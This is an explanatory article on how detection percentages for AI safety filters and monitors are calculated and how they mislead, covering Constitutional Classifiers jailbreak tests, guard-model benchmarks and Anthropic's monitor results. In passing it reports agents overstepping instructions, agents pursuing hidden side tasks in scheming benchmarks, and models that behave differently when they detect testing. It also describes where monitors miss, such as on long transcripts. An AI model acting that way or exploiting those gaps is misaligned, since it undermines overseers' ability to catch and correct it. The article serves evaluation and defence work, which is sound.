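# What percentage claims about catching harmful AI outputs measure

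## The four counts behind a detection percentage

Companies that offer AI chatbots and AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by writing and running code) use automated safety systems. They often summarize a system's performance as the percentage of harmful requests, answers or actions that it catches, blocks or flags. That percentage is one count divided by another. It leaves out how often the system stops something harmless and how rare harmful cases are, so two systems that both "catch 95%" can perform very differently.

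Some of these systems are filters, which can block or reroute a request or an answer before the user gets the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one on its Fable 5 model. When a request appears to involve restricted biology, the filter sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Opus 5 also has filters that run on every user request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

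Other systems are monitors, which read conversations or an agent's actions and flag some for review, often afterwards. OpenAI runs one on the coding agents its own staff use. It reads 99.9% of their traffic and sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The 99.9% is the monitor's coverage, meaning the share of relevant traffic on which it runs. This is different from a detection rate, because a monitor could read nearly all the traffic and still miss most of the harm in it.

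### Taking apart a claim of 95%

One of the best-known detection figures comes from Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that Anthropic's researchers described in January 2025. It uses one language model to check what the user sends and another to check Claude's answer as it appears, cutting it off if necessary. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. (A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.) The company's announcement of 3 February, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gave the remaining success rate as 4.4% and added that the system had refused over 95% of attempts. VentureBeat's headline, *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, omitted all the conditions on the claim.

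The attempts were not messages from real users. The researchers started from ten questions about chemical weapons and generated about 10,000 attack prompts from them by machine, combining published jailbreak techniques with ciphers, translations and rewordings. They then threw out every prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a version of the model without safety training, so the set held only attacks that work on an undefended model. Anthropic's announcement mentions the 10,000 prompts. Sharma and colleagues tie the 95% to "held-out" attempts, and the held-out part of the set had 5,681 prompts, which used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. (VentureBeat's article has the 10,000 prompts as training material, which is wrong: they were the exam.)

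The percentage also depends on whether it counts Claude's own refusals. Out of every 100 of these attacks, Claude alone refused 14 and let 86 through. With the classifiers on, 4.4 got through, so Claude and the classifiers together refused 95.6. That is the "over 95%", and it includes attacks that Claude would have refused anyway. Adding the classifiers cut the number getting through from 86 to 4.4, a reduction of 81.6 out of 86, or 94.9%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* switches to this second denominator when it describes the same result, and its 95% refers to attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's own training.

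Both figures are close to 95% only because Claude alone stopped so few of the attacks. If it had refused 80 of the 100 by itself and the classifiers had brought the total to the same 95.6, the classifiers would have caught 15.6 of the remaining 20, or 78%. Anyone who wants to use the same classifiers with a different model needs the classifiers' own share, because the total includes the original model's refusals.

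The attack set contained no harmless requests. Anthropic measured the effect on ordinary users separately, on 5,000 conversations from its Claude.ai service, and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

### The counts and the ratios

To score a filter or monitor, an evaluator needs to know whether the system flagged each item and whether the item was harmful. A person or another model judges the harm, and the evaluator treats this judgment, called the reference label, as the truth. Together, the flag and the label put each item in one of four categories.

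| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | caught (true positive) | missed (false negative) |
| **Harmless** | false alarm (false positive) | passed (true negative) |

Doctors have long used the same table for diagnostic tests, with disease in place of harm and a positive result in place of a flag. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* gives a recent description of the table.

Recall is the number of harmful items caught divided by the number of all harmful items. It is also called the detection rate, the true positive rate and, in medicine, sensitivity. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all harmless items. Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate uses only the bottom row, so an evaluator can measure each on a separate set of examples without knowing how common harmful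 items are in the real world.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, so it depends on counts of both harmful and harmless items. It matters most to people who review the flags and to users whose requests are blocked. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. The flag rate is the share of all items, harmful or not, that the system flags. If a filter blocks what it flags, its flag rate contributes to the refusal rate, which is the share of all requests refused by either the filter or the model itself.

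Anthropic's 95.6% is the recall of Claude plus classifiers on a set of synthetic attacks, the 94.9% is the recall of the classifiers on the attacks that beat Claude, and the 0.38 points are a rise in the refusal rate on live traffic. None of these figures is a precision, and calculating precision from them requires a base rate.

The flag rate is the easiest of these ratios to measure because it needs no reference labels, but for the same reason one can learn little from it alone. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's monitor of coding agents read tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which staff triggered on purpose to test it. The flag rate for such alerts was therefore at most about 0.01%. One would expect that rate from an excellent monitor watching well-behaved agents, but a monitor that misses nearly everything could also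 produce it.

Two further ratios each summarize the table in one number. Accuracy is the share of all items that the system gets right, caught plus passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the caught items divided by the sum of twice the caught items, the false alarms and the misses. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Developers' tools often report F1 alongside precision and recall. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, for instance, scores a filter on a labelled dataset and returns all three.

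Most systems produce a score rather than a plain yes or no, and the developer picks a threshold above which an item counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold can add both catches and false alarms but never removes either. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Sharma and colleagues set up an early prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers to favour robustness, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A recall figure is therefore close to meaningless without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

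### A million conversations

The ratio that surprises people is precision, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Take N conversations with base rate b, and a system with recall r and false positive rate f. There are bN harmful conversations, of which the system flags rbN. There are (1 − b)N harmless ones, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

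precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a system with a recall of 95% screens 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. It catches 95 and misses 5. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged conversations are harmful, so precision is 0.9%. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, there are about 500 false alarms and precision rises to 16%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of that size on production traffic for the successor to the 2025 classifiers. The table compares both versions with a system that never flags anything.

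| Per 1,000,000 conversations, 100 harmful | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Missed | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 | 0 |
| Passed | 989,901 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 16% | undefined |
| Flag rate | 1.01% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
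| F1 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0 |

The system that does nothing has the highest accuracy of the three. It is right about all 999,900 harmless conversations and wrong only about the 100 harmful ones it was meant to catch. Accuracy is a poor measure wherever harm is rare, and a claim of "99% accurate" should carry no weight unless it comes with the share of items that were harmful.

Precision here depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, f. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision at the 1% false positive rate only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of all flags to be genuine, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless conversations.

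Developers have reported base rates of around one in 10,000 for at least some kinds of risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania, which is the same 100 in a million. Its estimate for signs of suicidal thinking was 0.05%. These figures concern people in distress, not attackers, so they don't measure how many users want help with a weapon, but they show how low a base rate can be. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

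Researchers who do adjust for rarity have to choose a base rate, and that choice strongly affects the precision they report. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must foresee an unethical action before it happens, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. This is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is a stand-in for the unknown rate of model misbehaviour. It sets what it calls lenient limits for a useful monitor, a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and none of the models it tested did well enough on both for real-world use. By the formula, those limits allow a false positive rate of about 2.8%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the precision of a monitor that only just met them would fall from 70% to 0.27%.

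The formula treats r and f as fixed while b changes, which is the working assumption in medicine. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes a test with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate, whose precision is 82% where half the patients are ill and 19% where one in twenty is. The same text says this requires similar settings, patients and reference standards, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns that features of the study and the population can shift recall and the false positive rate too. AI filters often don't meet this condition. A developer who deliberately fills a test set with difficult cases will measure a lower recall than the system has on everyday harm, and one who fills it with blunt requests will measure a higher one.

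F1 also depends on how rare harmful conversations are, though less visibly, because it is calculated partly from precision. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the system with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95, misses 5 and raises one false alarm, which gives an F1 of 0.97. On the million conversations, the same system with the same error rates has an F1 of 0.02. Both figures are correct, so a vendor can truthfully report the 0.97.

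### How sure the number is

Each of these ratios comes from a sample, and a small sample is compatible with a wide range of true rates. A confidence interval expresses this range, usually at a level of 95%, which means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how much sample size matters. In auto mode, a filter decides whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may take a risky action, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic tested the filter on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the filter missed 17% of them, or about nine. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate (by Wilson's method) is roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the filter missed 5.7%, with an interval of only about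 4% to 7%. The real cases are more interesting but scarcer, since each requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in an actual session and a person to notice and label it.

The interval for the 2025 figure of 4.4% is narrow, about 4.0% to 4.8% if all 10,000 prompts are treated as the sample. However, it accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. The prompts were variations on ten questions, so the range applies to more prompts generated the same way, but it may not hold for other questions or for techniques nobody had thought of in January 2025.

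People who work on these systems disagree about which number to use. Some think developers should score every system on the same labelled test set, since otherwise a difference between two recall figures may come from the examples rather than the systems. Others think only results on live traffic matter, because how rare harm is and how users behave determine how many flags are false and how much harm the system misses. A third group would rather measure how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get past the system than use percentages, since an attacker who fails can try again.

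## The view that a shared test set gives the fairest number

Anthropic's 95% comes from attacks that its own researchers generated, so it can't be compared with another company's 97% on different prompts. People who build and rank guard models avoid this problem by testing every system on the same examples with the same labels. (A guard model is a language model that developers use as a filter, solely to classify text as safe or unsafe.) If the examples are unusually easy, they are easy for every system.

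Sharing the examples also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one filter catches 850 of 1,000 harmful prompts and a second catches 820 of a different 1,000. Two equally good filters would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time, through chance in which prompts were drawn. If both filters are tested on the same 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can set aside those on which they agree and count the rest. Suppose the first filter alone caught 50 and the second alone caught 20. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, squares the difference between those counts and divides by their sum. The result is 30²/70, or 12.9, and equally good filters would produce a value that high only about three times in 10,000. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied this test to ten guard models and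 1,445 prompts and found that the leading model's margin over each of the others was statistically significant.

A fixed test is also easy to repeat. Young reran five of the models with seven differently worded instructions, for a total of more than 50,000 classifications. The accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard model from Google, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, varied by one percentage point. A vendor who can choose the wording can advertise the 69.3%. Much of the appeal of a fixed test is that anyone with the prompts, the labels and the model can discover this effect of wording in an afternoon.

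### Building and scoring the test

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, is a fairly typical example. It combines three open datasets. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written prompts. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts contain words that people associate with unsafe requests, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary will wrongly flag them.

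The company dropped items without usable labels and had every model classify the remaining 7,232 prompts. A program turned each model's reply into "safe" or "unsafe" and compared it with the dataset's label. Each model got one F1 score per dataset, and its headline number is the plain average of the three.

Guard models are hard to test on equal terms because some have a built-in list of forbidden categories, while others apply whatever policy the developer writes. Artificial Analysis ran each model the way its makers document. For the models that need a policy, it wrote broad ones, kept them unchanged across the three datasets and published them in full. Publishing them matters because NVIDIA was a partner in the project and several NVIDIA models are in the ranking. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and a rival who doubts this can rerun it.

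How to weight the test sets in the average is also a choice. Equal weights keep ToxicChat's 5,083 prompts from dominating the result, but they also give a third of the weight to XSTest's 450, so one XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. Only 200 of the XSTest prompts are unsafe, and a recall of 90% on 200 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%, so two models a few points apart may not really differ.

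Smaller tests than this can fail to rank the models they compare. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, had 23 models judge the same 132 instructions to an AI agent. The models scored from 0.66 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every harmful item scores above every harmless one. None was reliably better than Ray's reference model, which scored 0.81. For a typical pair of models, the test could only have detected a gap of about 0.10 or more.

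In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 openly available guard models on a large test set of 79,331 samples from four public datasets, 54.7% of them unsafe. They rank the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging something harmless. The table shows five of the models. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary filter that flags every sample.

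| Model (parameters) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4 billion) | 84% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety (8 billion) | 77% | 75% | 0.76 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 45% | 82% | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard (12 billion) | 33% | 79% | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20 billion) | 25% | 81% | 0.38 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 55% | 0.71 |

Two of the largest models, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, missed two-thirds and 75% of the unsafe samples, respectively. Harsh and colleagues describe such models as dangerously conservative and suggest that their developers may have tuned them to avoid false alarms. They also describe an inverse relation between size and performance, but the correlation they report is 0.21, which is weakly positive and, with 14 models, indistinguishable from zero. This evidence shows at most that size doesn't help much.

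The imaginary filter would rank first on recall alone. Even on F1 it would rank seventh, ahead of eight real guard models, because more than half of the samples are unsafe and flagging every sample is right more often than wrong. Qwen Guard ranked first, but its recall, its precision and the test's mix of unsafe and harmless samples imply that it flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, which is too many for most products.

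The 46% probably overstates the trouble Qwen Guard would cause in a real product, since all the harmless samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset built to study toxic language. In Young's test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts, nearly all of which were ordinary conversation. Artificial Analysis says, more sensibly, that which error matters more depends on the product. A clinical tool or a child-safety system should put recall first and accept more false alarms, whereas a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses more easily than frequent wrongful refusals.

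Some of the choices that most affect a ranking are about how to convert a model's reply into a verdict. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful in some contexts. Harsh and colleagues counted that label as unsafe, and Qwen Guard ranked first. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have dropped from 84% to 47%, its precision would have risen from 69% to 89%, and it would have ranked tenth.

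Replies that contain no verdict raise a similar problem. In Young's test, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts, let 12.5% through, and gave no verdict on the other 37.6%, sometimes because it began to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. The model would stop 87.5% of harmful prompts in a product that blocks when the reply is unreadable, and 49.9% in one that lets those prompts through. Young counted unreadable replies as errors, while Harsh and colleagues excluded them from their scores. Evaluators who share a test set can still count these replies differently unless they also share scoring rules.

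### How the mix of examples moves F1

The table shows a hypothetical filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, run on three sets of 10,000 items that differ only in how many are harmful. The set in the middle column has roughly the same share of harmful items as ToxicChat.

| Per 10,000 items | 50% harmful | 7% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 4,500 | 630 | 90 |
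| Missed | 500 | 70 | 10 |
| False alarms | 250 | 465 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 58% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.26 even though the filter's error rates stay the same. A filter that scores 0.70 on ToxicChat can therefore be as good as one that scores 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe. A vendor who quotes only the XSTest score reports an F1 that is 0.22 higher without having a better filter.

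Defenders of shared tests can answer that every system faces the same mix of harmful and harmless examples. That makes the ranking fair for recall and the false positive rate, but not for F1. Suppose a sensitive filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, while a cautious one has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. If half the test items are harmful, the sensitive filter has the higher F1, 0.93 to 0.88. If 1% are harmful, the cautious filter does, 0.57 to 0.16. Whoever decides how many harmless examples go into the test can therefore affect which system ranks first.

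Harsh and colleagues' benchmark shows the effect on real outputs. Most of their samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, which gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They treated anything above 0.5 as unsafe, then recomputed the results with other cut-offs. At 0.3, 90.6% of the samples count as unsafe and Qwen Guard's F1 is 0.82. At 0.7, 24.5% count as unsafe and its F1 is 0.49, although the model's replies are the same in both cases.

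Moving the cut-off changes which texts count as unsafe as well as how many, so the mix isn't the only thing at work. It is most of it, though. If Qwen Guard's two error rates had stayed at their values for 0.5, the change of mix alone would have taken F1 from 0.89 to 0.52. (Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there. In their results for the top five models it peaks at 0.4.)

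This is easy to fix, and Artificial Analysis partly does so by plotting each model's recall against the share of safe content it allows, which is one minus the false positive rate. A deployer can calculate precision for any base rate from those two rates, but not from F1 alone.

### Whether a score carries over to other examples

A deployer will use the filter on examples that are in nobody's test set, so the score's value depends on how well it predicts performance on new examples. Young checked this by splitting the 1,445 prompts into about 1,300 from published datasets and 145 that Young wrote for the study, which often framed the request as business or research. Every model did worse on the new prompts.

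| Model | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) | 56.2% | 49.7% |

These figures are accuracies, and the published set contains about 500 harmless prompts while the new set has only ten, so part of each drop could come from the change in mix. Young also gives separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts, from which recall can be estimated. Qwen3Guard's recall was about 90% on the published harmful prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones. At either end of that range, the drop is far larger than the margin of error, which is about eight points for 145 prompts.

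Granite Guardian 3.2, by contrast, had similar recall on both sets, with about 50% on the published prompts and between 46% and 53% on the new ones. Young commends it for having the smallest gap and suggests that it may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. It did do better than Qwen3Guard on these new prompts, but it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts. A filter can have no gap because it does equally badly on everything, and such a filter would score well under Young's proposal to make the size of the gap the primary measure of a guard model.

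The others may have fallen so far because their developers trained them on the published prompts or very similar ones. WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest all date from 2023 or 2024, so every guard model released since could have been trained on them. The new prompts may also have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and a few of the labels are debatable. Young acknowledges being unable to tell from the data whether memorization or the change in the kind of prompt caused the drop. The distinction matters less to a deployer than to a scientist, because in either case 91% was a poor forecast of how the filter would handle requests it had not seen.

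Results from different public tests agree to some extent. A Qwen model came first in the overall rankings by Young and by Harsh and colleagues, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, came second in one and third in the other. This agreement only weakly supports the idea that such rankings measure something general, because both tests rely on published prompts.

Different test sets can give very different scores for the same model. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, from OpenAI, gives the 20-billion-parameter model an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat. On the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, the same model scores 38%. ToxicChat has a much smaller share of harmful items, which by itself should lower F1, so the mix can't explain why OpenAI's figure is twice as high. The difference must come from the examples, the labels or the instructions. GPT-OSS Safeguard applies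 whatever written policy a developer gives it, so its score measures the model and the policy together. To interpret the claim that it misses 75% of unsafe content, developers need to know what policy it was given.

A table in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows the same thing for a monitor. The report concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company's staff were using heavily as an agent. One of the monitors on that internal use reads both the instructions and the agent's output. It checks only a sample of some kinds of traffic, and a second stage discards most of its flags before a person sees them. Anthropic ran this monitor on a range of fixed test sets, including benchmarks in which an agent pursues a forbidden side task alongside its ordinary work.

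| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side-task attempts, agent reasons at length | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena side-task attempts, agent does not | 94% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 successful side tasks | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 transcripts | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
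| MonitorBench Hard, longer transcripts | 63% |
| MonitorBench Hard, longest transcripts | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

All of these figures describe the same monitor. A company that wanted a good headline could choose 100%, and a critic could choose 32%, but neither choice would be quite fair. Synthetic misbehaviour tends to be blatant, and Anthropic notes that the longest transcripts are less like its actual set-up, where the monitor runs many times during a single transcript. The row with real incidents is closest to what a deployer cares about, but it contains only seven transcripts. The 1% in the last row is instead the flag rate on traffic that is presumably almost all harmless, so a lower number is better there.

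The table also gives the strongest evidence for fixed tests, because it includes results for an earlier version of the monitor that gave its verdict without first reasoning in writing. Adding the reasoning raised the share flagged from 70% to 93% on Minimal-LinuxBench and from 92% to 100% on the synthetic transcripts. The share fell from 90% to 87% on MonitorBench Hard and rose from 0.3% to 1% on ordinary traffic. With only the figures for ordinary traffic, Anthropic's staff would have known that the monitor was flagging about three times as much, but not whether it was catching more. So the fixed sets were useful for comparing two versions of one system, even though none of them gives the rate at which it catches real misbehaviour.

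Monitors of agents are harder to test because recent models often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

### What an average hides

Overall recall is an average weighted by how many samples of each kind of harm the test contains. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, 73% of the unsafe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, and these are mostly insults, threats, profanity and hate speech. This mix largely explains Llama Guard's overall recall of 33%. The model caught 81% of the samples about violence and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 12% of the profanity. The 33% is therefore little reason to reject Llama Guard for a product where swearing is acceptable. The same reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-OSS Safeguard, at least under the instructions it was given, because it caught only 37% of the violent samples.

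A shared test set gives zero weight to anything it leaves out. Harsh and colleagues follow a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that separates safety from security, so they removed samples about terrorism, weapons and cybercrime. Their benchmark therefore doesn't show how well any of the 14 models would stop questions about chemical weapons, which is the job of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

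An average can also hide differences between groups. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card breaks performance down by age, sex and race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, draw attention to the results by race. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images in the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% in the others, so the miss rate was two and a half to four times as high for images of Black children.

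A single overall figure would have hidden this gap. If one abuse image in ten were tagged as Black and recall on the others were 88%, overall recall would be about 85%, which would give no one a reason to look further. Rodriguez and colleagues say their reading holds only if the test set is true to life. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure how people look. If the images tagged as Black were darker or of poorer quality than such images usually are, the test set would exaggerate the gap. Recall would still be lower on those images, and the cause would still need to be found.

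### Hidden items, renewal and separate results

Defenders of shared tests accept most of these criticisms but see them as arguments for better tests. An evaluator can keep the test items secret so that no developer can train on them, and Young recommends judging guard models on held-out prompts for this reason. But outsiders then can't inspect the labels or rerun the test, and reproducibility was one of the main attractions of a shared test. Secrecy is also harder to maintain when a filter runs only on its maker's servers. Artificial Analysis could run most of the models it tested on machines it controlled, but it had to send its prompts to OpenAI to test that company's moderation service. After the first such run, the operator has the prompts, and the evaluator has to trust it not to train on them.

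Regularly replacing the test items deals with the leak by making old items worthless. Young cites LiveBench, a test of general AI ability whose makers update the questions every month from recent sources. But scores from different months are then not comparable, since a drop from 85% to 80% may only mean that the new batch is harder. The evaluator has to run every system again on each new batch or keep some old items in it for comparison. Rerunning every guard model is realistic because they need little compute, but writing and labelling new harmful prompts every month takes much more work. The evaluator can also publish each batch once it expires, so that outsiders can check the labels, though only after the batch has been used.

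The third reply is to publish results by category and by group, either alongside the average or in place of it. This needs no secrecy and would have exposed most of the problems above, from Llama Guard's profanity to the image classifier's misses. But it requires many more examples. Measuring a recall of 90% to within three points either way takes about 384 harmful items, so the eight categories of Harsh and colleagues would need over 3,000, with the same number in each category. Their benchmark has more than ten times that many unsafe samples, but they are spread very unevenly, and examples are hardest to find for rare kinds of harm.

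Child-safety classifiers would benefit from a shared test more than most systems would, but one is harder to set up for them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* says that organizations deploy these classifiers widely with little standard documentation of their failures or biases. Rodriguez and colleagues add that no one can tell whether OpenAI's rivals do better on images of Black children, because those rivals don't publish figures for them. An outside evaluator can't assemble a public test set, since possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Such an organization could in principle run every vendor's classifier on the same hidden images and publish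 recall for each group.

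## The view that only live traffic shows what a filter does

A hidden test set could show which of two classifiers catches more abuse on the same images, but a company couldn't use it to work out how many reviewers to hire, because that depends on what users upload. Companies that run services therefore tend to put less weight on test scores than on what a filter does to their own traffic.

They argue that because harm is rare, most of the people who notice a filter are harmless users and the staff who check its flags. In the million-conversation example, the system with a 1% false positive rate raised 10,094 flags and the one with a 0.05% rate raised 595. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours on the first system and about 50 on the second, for the same 95 catches.

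A test set predicts this workload poorly, even when its harmless examples are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two versions of Anthropic's filter to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Claude's production traffic, one version refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the other's 0.038%. The two versions guarded different Claude models in Anthropic's tests, so a difference in the traffic may explain part of the gap. Invented harmless prompts would presumably predict the workload even less accurately.

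Test sets can also be too small. A filter that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless prompts will most likely flag none in a test set with 250 of them, and so will a filter that wrongly flags 0.05%. On live traffic, the first would cause four times as many false alarms as the second. Measuring rates this low takes many thousands of harmless examples, which a working service receives every minute.

### Intrusion alarms

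Computer security researchers made this argument long before chatbots. An intrusion detection system watches a network's logs for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds some. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the performance of such a system is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to detect intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test for a rare disease and admitted to finding the test's low precision surprising too.

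False alarms can also undo good detection. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 log entries a day, an intruder causes 50 of them, and the system catches all 50. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless entries, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 20 alarms in 21 are false. Staff may then stop reading the alarms carefully. If they do, the company will miss some intrusions even though the system's recall is 100%. This is perhaps the best reason for a company to care about false alarms even if it cares only about catching harm.

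### Prevalence on social platforms

Axelsson's analysis concerns the alarms. Social platforms also worry about how much harmful material users see despite the filters. They measure this as prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules.

YouTube calls its version the violative view rate. The Star's *YouTube says rule-breaking videos get scant views* (2021) describes it as the percentage of views that come from content violating the company's policies. When YouTube (2021) introduced the measure, it put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%. It also said the rate had fallen by more than 70% since the same quarter of 2017, which implies it had been above 0.5%.

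To estimate such a rate, a platform draws a random sample of views and asks reviewers whether the content in each one breaks the rules. Because it samples views rather than videos, a forbidden video that a million people watch affects the rate far more than one the platform removes after three views. If YouTube's range is a 95% confidence interval, reviewers would have had to label about 650,000 views in a simple random sample to get a range that narrow.

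Meta publishes prevalence estimates for Facebook and Instagram in its enforcement reports. The reports were quarterly until the end of 2025, when *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to two a year to match the timing of reports that European Union law requires. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the first on the new schedule, came out in March and covers enforcement in the second half of 2025.

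Prevalence is closer to what the public cares about than a detection rate is, because it measures the harm that got through. But it depends on the whole service, not just the filter. Suppose 1% of what users post on one platform is harmful and its filter catches 90% of it, while another platform has no filter but only 0.1% of what users post there is harmful. If people view all posts equally, prevalence is about 0.1% on both. YouTube's 70% fall may be due in large part to its investment in machine learning, as the company suggests, but better recommendations or fewer forbidden uploads would also have lowered the rate.

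Prevalence can change when the rules change, even if the content and the filter stay the same. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling early in 2025, which turned some previously acceptable videos into violations and slightly raised the violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Comparisons across years need to account for such changes, and comparisons across companies are harder still because each company has its own rules and users.

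### Why a refusal rate is not a false positive rate

AI companies more often publish refusal rates from live traffic. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.38% for its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers and 0.05% for the successor it described in January 2026.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage, which reads the model's internal activity and takes little computing power, passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage that takes more. For every query the system would have refused, about 110 went through the second stage. An operator needs this kind of figure to budget for computing power and can get it only from real traffic.

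Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries, including harmful ones, that were refused, so it isn't a false positive rate. The table shows three hypothetical situations that would each give a refusal rate of 0.05%.

| Per 1,000,000 queries, 500 refused | None harmful | 100 harmful | 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and refused | 0 | 95 | 500 |
| Harmful and missed | 0 | 5 | 500 |
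| Harmless and refused | 500 | 405 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Precision | 0% | 19% | 100% |
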